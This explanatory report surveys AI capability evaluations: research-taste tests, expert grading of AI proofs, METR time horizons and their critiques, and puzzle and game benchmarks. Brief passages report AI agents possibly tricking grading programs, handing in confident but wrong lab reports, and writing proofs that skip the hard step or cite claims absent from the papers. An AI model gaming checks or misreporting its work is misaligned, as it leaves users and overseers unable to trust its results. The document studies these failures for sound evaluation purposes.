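In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ask which of two AI safety proposals is better, a judgement that nobody can check with an overnight experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researcher felt strongly confident.

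Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of it.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is slightly less than two standard errors above guessing. If ten models guessed at random, the best would score that high about a third of the time. TASTE is therefore decent evidence that models lag behind people, but it can't rank the models.

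#### Why the results differ

On four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.12, roughly level with the best experts, but it did no better than chance on TASTE. The contrast between the two tests' results therefore isn't due to their using different models.

Feedback is the most likely explanation. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment sees its poor score and can try something else, many times. In TASTE, it makes one choice and gets no result to learn from. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. These drops are consistent with the explanation, but with so few tasks they weren't statistically significant, and the experts hadn't worked under the harder conditions.

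TasteVal also rewards what worked, while TASTE rewards agreement with researchers, who may share the same mistaken preferences. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see whether the preferred ones led to better research. A model with sound judgement could therefore score badly on TASTE, but someone would have to run the projects to show it.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a panel of graders in *IdeaTaste*. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Under this method, a good idea that the field overlooked earns no credit.

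A laboratory that wants AI to choose its own safety research should put more weight on TASTE, despite its faults, because many safety questions can't be scored quickly. However, TASTE's creators say in a forum post that it is uncertain how well taste learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems that can't be checked.

### What expert grading costs

First Proof's 30 referees spent two days grading the 39 answers from June. At eight hours a day, that is 480 hours, or about 12 hours per answer. The referees received modest research funding instead of an hourly wage, but at $150 an hour their time would have cost $72,000, or roughly $1,850 per answer, compared with about $12 for each answer OpenAI's model produced. Williams told Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

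The samples are small because of the same arithmetic. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within five points either way takes about 140 problems. With three referees for every problem, as in June, that would require 420 specialists.

AI companies are an obvious source of funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to First Proof while it tested their systems. Hiding the systems' names from referees partly guards against bias. The organisers also barred contributors to the June batch from working for AI companies during the project, and said they would not use the donations to pay the editorial board.

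#### When experts disagree

Referees usually agree on whether a proof works, because one can point to the broken step and the others can check it. Their disagreements in June were often about how serious a flaw was. Howlett puts ProofCouncil's June score at "six or seven" and OpenAI's model at four to five, because some answers were on the border between minor and major revisions. On a test of ten problems, one borderline answer changes the score by ten percentage points.

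Experts agree much less about plans. Before they discussed the proposals, TASTE's researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%. Some early disagreements were real differences about whether a method would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

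Discussion among the experts takes little effort and is worth copying. The filters are more of a trade-off because they remove close calls, where a research group most needs good judgement. A test maker can keep the contested pairs in a separate set and report how the experts split on each.

#### Wrong answers that look right

Wrong AI proofs can be harder to spot than a weak student's, which often look wrong. The June referees repeatedly saw AI proofs that spelled out the routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one, sometimes with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". One answer to the question about weights and coins relied on two claims attributed to published papers. Neither seemed to be in those papers, and referees found a counterexample to one. To catch this, a referee has to open the cited paper and test the claim, which takes much longer than judging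 whether the argument reads well.

AI agents' laboratory reports can also be plausible but wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which puts agents to work in simulated versions of real laboratories, examined 126 of their reports. Of these, 69 were plausible but wrong, 43 were correct, and the rest were incomplete or missing. Agents that failed usually handed in a confident wrong report rather than an unfinished one. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead their readers.

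### Whether AI can share the grading

Some contests already attract too many answers for people to read. The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of mathematical questions and conjectures, received 228 submissions, according to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026). Without duplicates and strays, about 168 were left. Refereeing them at 12 hours each would have taken about 2,000 hours, so the organisers used an AI-assisted process instead.

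AI graders are too generous when they work alone. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human experts on university-level proofs and found that the AI graders gave higher marks on the whole, with Claude Opus 4.5 raising the average by as much as 0.18. Lenient grading is a particular problem here because it tends to pass the polished wrong answers that take up the most of people's time.

Model graders do much better when they have the correct answer to compare against. *TwinLab-Bench* used a small DeepSeek model to label its 126 reports by comparing them with the hidden correct findings. When people checked 29 borderline labels, they changed one. First Proof's method provides a similar reference, because each problem comes with a human proof. But comparing final statements can't detect a bad proof of a true result, and a valid proof may look nothing like the human one.

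Strict grading instructions may help when there is no reference answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four models from different developers review each answer separately. They must list everything the problem requires and may not fill in missing steps, a rule aimed at proofs that skip the hard part. Agreement among the four models is still weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts, because models trained on much the same text probably miss some of the same errors.

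For now, AI graders are most useful for deciding what experts read first. In the example of 500 answers, experts would read the 44 that the validator passed, which at 12 hours each would take about 530 hours instead of 6,000. But the validator would also have rejected five correct answers, so experts should read a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate how many correct ones it misses.

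Before relying on such a screen, a test maker can try it on answers that people have already graded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) did this with First Proof's June referee reports. Its checkers could search the web but not GitHub or First Proof's site, where they might have found the verdicts, and they first had to confirm that each proof addressed the assigned problem. For research plans, however, a model that scores near chance on TASTE should not decide which proposals the experts see.

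## Timing tasks by how long they take a person

A score of 60% means little to someone who has never seen the questions. METR instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about a working week for the best models of autumn 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

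The procedure has five steps, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set from early 2026 has 228, which take a person anything from a second to just under 30 hours. Each has self-contained instructions, and a program decides whether the result passes.
2. Skilled people do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert or researcher usually estimates its length.
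3. Staff choose a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six to eight times on each real task. Reviewers check suspicious runs, in case the agent tricked the grading program instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of human time. Similar tasks count for less, so each member of a family of four gets half the weight of a task on its own.
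5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One task in *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

The choice of average in step 2 affects a task's estimated length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimates that using ordinary averages would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

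#### A worked example

The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch AI's capability index. In terms of doublings, it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 2-hour task is three doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3, or −1.8, and the success rate is 86%. A success rate of 80% needs an exponent of about −1.39, which corresponds to a task 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours.

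| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

Another model with the same 16-hour 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 7.2 hours, more than twice as long as the first model's. A buyer who needs reliable results should therefore ask for both figures. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unusually flat curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

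The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which would be just under five minutes for the model in the table. METR doesn't publish such figures because it has too few tasks to support them. Kwa thinks supporting them would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

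### What a time horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

A model with a 16-hour horizon can also be much more likely to succeed on some 16-hour tasks than on others. METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day may therefore find that the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

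The people METR times are like new hires in that they don't know the project, and someone who does might finish much faster. A task also has to be a single, coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A horizon is an even weaker measure of how much of a job a model can do. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if an agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

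Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### From one hour to a working week

| Date | Tasks | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Just under an hour |
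| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| February 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | 228 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | A new set with much longer tasks | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the set, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a grader was easy to trick. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old results for models before GPT-4.

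The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. According to METR, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models themselves had not changed, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

Then Opus 4.6 outpaced the forecasts. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours.

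METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

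Those two figures fit the earlier results. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 12 hours to 40 takes a little over six months, and GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. At the old seven-month rate, the same increase would have taken a year. If the faster rate holds, a 40-hour horizon in September will grow to roughly 80 hours by the end of December, which is between Cotra's two forecasts.

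### How the measure saturated

Time horizons were meant to stay useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks, since a task can always be longer, but in practice evaluators ran out of long enough tasks. METR noted in February 2026 that people had finished most of the original tasks in eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

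The interval is wide because few tasks are long enough to make the model fail consistently. The curve's position at 12 hours therefore depends heavily on its slope, which is determined mostly by results on much easier tasks. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Without a few odd failures on easy tasks, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner.

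A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect, making every curve slightly too flat until March 2026. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, a race to train a small language model. From that evidence, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

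METR's first two sets of tasks therefore remained useful for little more than a year, about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4. But the time scale is still usable, because a test maker can add 40-hour tasks and still compare new models with old ones, whereas scores on a harder exam can't be compared directly with scores on the exam it replaced. The comparison is only approximate, since changing the tasks in the January revision also changed the trend.

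### Tasks that call for judgement

Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that has no automatic check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

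METR chose such tasks because they bear on whether AI can take over AI research. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding or mathematics, because success may take years to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised exaggerated claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

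The results agree with what METR had seen in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information. They also fit the contrast between TASTE and TasteVal, in which models did far better when they could run experiments and see the scores.

The design task would be more informative with a human comparison, because a strict panel might reject most of its colleagues' ideas too. A test maker who copies the task should mix in designs by researchers and hide who wrote each one. The philosophy task is easier to repeat, because each new model's scores can be compared with the same human scores.

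The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November results describes work whose outcome can be checked. There is no comparable trend for judgement yet, and two tasks are too few to establish one.

### How far to trust the human times

Most criticism of time horizons concerns how the human times are measured. An agent's success or failure is usually clear, but a task's length depends on who did it, whether they finished, and how METR assigned a length when nobody had.

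#### Estimated times

METR's January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. Across all 228 tasks in the set, 29% had an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Barry calculated that, in 80% of cases, a single person's time is within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and an estimate is within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high, so they are probably easier than they look, and the best models' horizons are too long. Barry's correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

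Kwa replies that the trend matters more than any single horizon, and that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, there were nearly 14 doublings between it and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon were really 6 hours, there would be one fewer doubling, and the average doubling time would be only 8% longer.

This defence is weaker for recent progress. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 1.2 doublings above Opus 4.5's, and an error of one doubling that affected only the longest tasks would wipe out most of that gain. Kwa acknowledges this and credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

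#### Failed attempts

Suppose one engineer finishes a task in three hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. METR counts only the two successes and records a length of about three and a half hours, even though the third engineer needed more than eight. It excludes failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This roughly offsets Barry's 30% cut for noisy times. The two adjustments come from separate analyses with different assumptions, so the near match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the published horizons aren't obviously biased in one direction.

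*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model's success rate with people's and looks for the longest tasks on which the model is still more reliable. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual horizon over the same period. The comparison is fairer in one way, since people don't finish every long task either. But contractors who gave up for unrelated reasons make people look less reliable than they are, which would make this horizon too long.

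#### What the robustness check found

ErnestScribbler's analysis, from 29 November 2026, is the broadest check of the human times so far. METR's method treats each task's length as exactly known. This analysis lets the length vary to reflect how few people attempted the task, whether they failed, and whether METR had only an estimate.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even before accounting for the uncertainty from its own limited results.

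Nobody has yet tested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest engineers. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and the chart would understate both recent models' horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks, but they are not precise enough to justify choosing one model over another because its horizon is 20% longer.

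### Why equal times can mean unequal difficulty

The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with human time.

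Task difficulty barely rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, since the most capable models have long passed 30 minutes.

Another flat stretch, where tasks get longer without getting much harder, might lie somewhere between 30 and 200 hours, where METR's earlier sets had no tasks. If so, a slightly better model would seem to leap from week-long tasks to month-long ones. A steep stretch, where difficulty rises quickly with length, would make progress appear to stall. Researchers couldn't detect either pattern until they had collected enough very long tasks and plotted their difficulty separately.

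Nguyen and Fithian's other main result is more favourable to METR. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published trend. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this affects the 80% horizon most. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the true figure more than easy ones raise it. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could instead double the 80% horizon. Since these corrections point in opposite directions, an 80% horizon is at best a rough guide.

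### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so a program can mark them, but real work is usually messier. In METR's own studies, agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

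In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. With a 33-fold gap, a model with an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about six minutes on OpenAI's.

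Naam's ratios compare real company data with an extrapolation through Epoch AI's capability index, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. METR had already warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Even a large gap wouldn't undermine the trend if it stayed constant, because real work would follow the same curve some years later.

His more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time won't apply to research work at all. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have given AI harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

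METR's supporters point out that other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, replied in a discussion on Transformer that those benchmarks have many of the same faults, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks. He added that developers train heavily for all of them. His argument considerably weakens the support that these benchmarks give METR's trend, but it doesn't show that the trend is false.

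*How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025, when the best horizons were between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range and had published their topics. A developer could have lengthened its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

Barry checked for one sign of this by removing the tasks whose full text is public, about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a model's horizon.

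Other testers can apply the same method to their own tasks, with similar limits. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It found that models ranked much the same under a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time a person needs. But it treats the horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, because they depend on the people and tasks used to calculate them.

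### The cost of timing week-long work

Suppose a test maker wants 30 tasks of 40 hours each, each completed successfully three times. That takes 3,600 hours, more than the 2,529 that Kwa and colleagues needed for their whole study. At $100 an hour, it costs $360,000. If half of all attempts fail after using the full time, the cost doubles. Thirty month-long tasks of 167 working hours, with three attempts at each, would cost $1.5 million even if every attempt succeeded.

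Another problem is that timing a month-long task takes at least a month, and the frontier horizon grows by about 21% in that time if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Judging by Barry's error figures, the test maker could save money by having experts estimate the lengths of all 30 tasks and timing one person on each of ten tasks chosen at random. This would cost about $40,000 and would show whether the experts' estimates were, on average, too high or too low by more than a factor of about 2.2. Individual tasks would still have random errors, but these would not distort the trend as a shared bias would. Timing one person on a task reduces the likely error only slightly, from a factor of four for an expert's estimate to a factor of three. Four successful attempts would reduce it to about 1.6 but take 160 hours per task.

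*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid timing people on most tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours, and predicts human times for new benchmarks. This should work best within the range of human times already measured. For much longer tasks, it depends on the relationship between difficulty and human time staying the same, which Nguyen and Fithian give good reason to doubt.

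#### When a long task becomes several short ones

Cotra raises a deeper problem that more money wouldn't solve. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But in a month-long software project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list, and a project that takes years nearly always divides into smaller pieces.

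If such projects can be divided into self-contained parts, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could complete far larger ones, with some agents planning the work and others doing the parts. The difference between a two-week horizon and a two-year one would then matter little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work into parts that people new to the project could do might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

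One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. By that measure, a project that 20 people could finish in a week counts as a week-long task, even if one person would need months. This might reflect difficulty better, but timing teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

### Rebuilding existing programs

Another way to get very long tasks is to have a model copy existing software. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page lists MirrorCode, which does this, among the group's own benchmarks. The model has to rebuild a working program without seeing its source code, and the copy has to behave like the original.

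For a program that converts data files, a tester could run thousands of files through both the original and the model's rebuilt version and compare the results. The original's output serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. Large programs that took people weeks or months to write also provide ready-made long tasks. The tester can rank models by counting how many programs each one rebuilds, and needs human times only to convert the results into a time horizon.

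A weakness of this design is that its tasks are even more clearly specified than METR's. An agent that is unsure what the program should do can run the original to find out, whereas a client who wants new software often hasn't decided. In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, Cotra thought agents could already do some extremely well-specified software projects that would take a person more than 100 hours. A high score on copying programs would therefore be poor evidence that a model can build new software from a vague request.

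Contamination is also a risk, since the source code of many popular programs is public and a model may have learned it in training. A test maker can reduce the risk by choosing obscure programs, or by changing some of a program's behaviour so that a memorised copy would fail.

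## Using puzzles and games that take hours

In a puzzle hunt, teams spend hours or a whole weekend on puzzles that come without instructions. Solvers must first work out what to do with a page of text, pictures or grids. The answer is nearly always a word or short phrase, so a program can check it instantly. A test maker therefore gets long tasks without having to time people or pay expert graders, and enthusiasts have already written thousands of puzzles. Long strategy games are just as easy to mark, because the game records who won.

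### From fifteen paintings to a place name

Kit Williams's picture book *Masquerade* (1979) is a famous forerunner of today's puzzle hunts. Williams buried a golden hare in Britain and hid its location in the book's 15 paintings, without telling readers how to look for it. The solution has four steps:

1. In each painting, draw lines from each creature's eyes through its longest fingers and toes. The lines end at letters in the painting's border.
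2. Read each painting's letters as a word or phrase. In order, they are: Catherine's, longfinger, over, shadows, earth, buried, yellow, amulet, midday, points, the, hour, in, light of equinox, look you.
3. Take the first letter of each. They spell CLOSE BY AMPTHILL, and Ampthill is a town in Bedfordshire.
4. Look for a Catherine there. Ampthill's park has a monument to Catherine of Aragon, and Williams had buried the hare where the tip of its shadow falls at midday on the equinox.

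Two physics teachers worked this out in 1982, but another man claimed the hare first. The Sunday Times reported in 1988 that he had learned the rough location through a former girlfriend of Williams's. A test that marks only the final answer would give the same point to him, to the teachers, and to a model that had read the solution online.

### EnigmaEval

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released EnigmaEval in February 2025. It has 1,184 puzzles, with 949 in the ordinary set and 235 in the hard set. They come from past events ranging from Puzzled Pint, a monthly puzzle evening in bars, to the MIT Mystery Hunt, where large teams solve puzzles over a weekend.

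Models could receive a puzzle as images of the original pages, or as a transcript with the necessary pictures. Comparing results on the two versions helps a tester separate trouble reading the page from trouble solving the puzzle.

When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the ordinary set, about 7%, and no model solved any of the hard puzzles. A model with even a 1.3% chance of solving each hard puzzle would have solved at least one about 95% of the time.

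By late 2025, the best models on Scale AI's leaderboard still solved fewer than a fifth of the puzzles. That result is a poor guide to today's models, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles more than doubled over the following year.

### Giving credit for the steps

PuzzleWorld, from June 2025, has 667 puzzle-hunt problems with written solution steps. The best model solved 14% of the puzzles but got 40% of the steps right, while most models solved only 1% or 2% of the puzzles. Step scores can distinguish a model that fails at the start of a puzzle from one that fails just before the end. However, a model that takes a different valid route may lose credit for steps it didn't need.

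*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) avoids that problem by using logic puzzles with explicit rules. In slitherlink, for example, the solver draws a single loop along the lines of a grid, and the grader can reject any move that makes the loop cross itself. A constraint-solving program has verified that each puzzle has exactly one solution. But a model that receives the rules doesn't have to work out what each puzzle requires, which is much of the difficulty of a puzzle hunt.

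These puzzles take dozens to hundreds of moves, so small differences in reliability compound. If a puzzle needs 100 correct moves and nothing can be undone, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time finishes 37% of puzzles. At 99.9% per move, it finishes 90%. A final-answer score can therefore rise sharply after a small improvement in per-move accuracy, and scoring each step would show that improvement earlier.

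### Ten attempts at an unfamiliar board game

Earthborne Rangers is a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that tests whether models get better at the game with practice. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play the tested part once.

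The test works as follows:

1. The model gets the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map. There are 21 objectives, which it has to discover for itself.
2. It plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. When its working history reaches 250,000 tokens, the software condenses it, so the model needs to keep notes. Claude Fable models get a higher limit because they do better with one.
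3. Only the last two playthroughs count. The score is the better of the two, as a percentage of the 21 objectives.
4. Epoch repeats the whole process five times for each model.

Scoring models on the better of two playthroughs favours inconsistent ones. Suppose one model always completes 10 objectives, while another is equally likely to complete 8 or 12. Both average 10 per playthrough, but the second gets at least one 12 in three out of four pairs, so the better of its two results averages 11.

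#### Why the first models didn't improve

Ou and Burnham (2026), in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, reported that the performance of three leading models stayed roughly level over 30 playthroughs, far below that of an expert, who achieved 20 objectives.

The models' main weakness was taking too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day, compared with 5.3 for random play.

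The models also tried too few decks. Ou and Burnham roughly counted 32 basic types, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes weren't the whole problem, though a later, more explicit guide helped more.

#### The card that changed the scores

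GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, the researcher who runs the test. The card let players bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the benchmark was meant to test. Epoch banned the card in September 2026.

Discovering a powerful card is a kind of learning, and Epoch AI accepts that the tactic was legitimate. But once one trick produces a perfect score, the benchmark can't distinguish between models that know it. Epoch checked several other leading models and found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores.

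The ban distorts the comparison with people because Epoch's human study ended in August, before the ban, and its top player had used the card. Models now have to match that player's score without it. Even so, frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

Thirteen people from the test makers' personal and professional networks completed the study. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses of up to 50% for high scores. They played through a text interface on the same game engine as the models. This group can't represent people in general, but its results show that a person can learn the game under these conditions.

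#### Separating practice from a good start

The leaderboard score doesn't isolate learning, because a model that starts at 15 objectives and never improves ranks above one that climbs from 5 to 14. To measure learning, Epoch also tests models with only two playthroughs, tells them that both count, and subtracts the resulting score from their score after ten playthroughs. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

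Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July finding was therefore out of date within months.

The comparison with people is less exact than that title suggests. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch measures people's improvement by subtracting their first two scores from their last two. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count and may have taken more risks in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. If so, models are even closer to people than the figures show. Epoch found no sign in the records that anyone had failed to take the early games seriously.

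Scores also depend on the test's settings. Before Epoch chose the limit at which it condenses a model's history, it tried two values. With the lower one, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

Generality Labs, an auditing company that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but said the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself" by failing to bring out models' full ability to learn. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before their history shrank. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models manage their own notes. That choice is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use, but it means a low score can't show that a model is unable to learn.

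### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, a player climbs a tower by winning card battles and adds cards to a deck along the way. A single defeat ends the run. Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark has models play the game through its on-screen interface, without help, and scores them by the share of runs they win.

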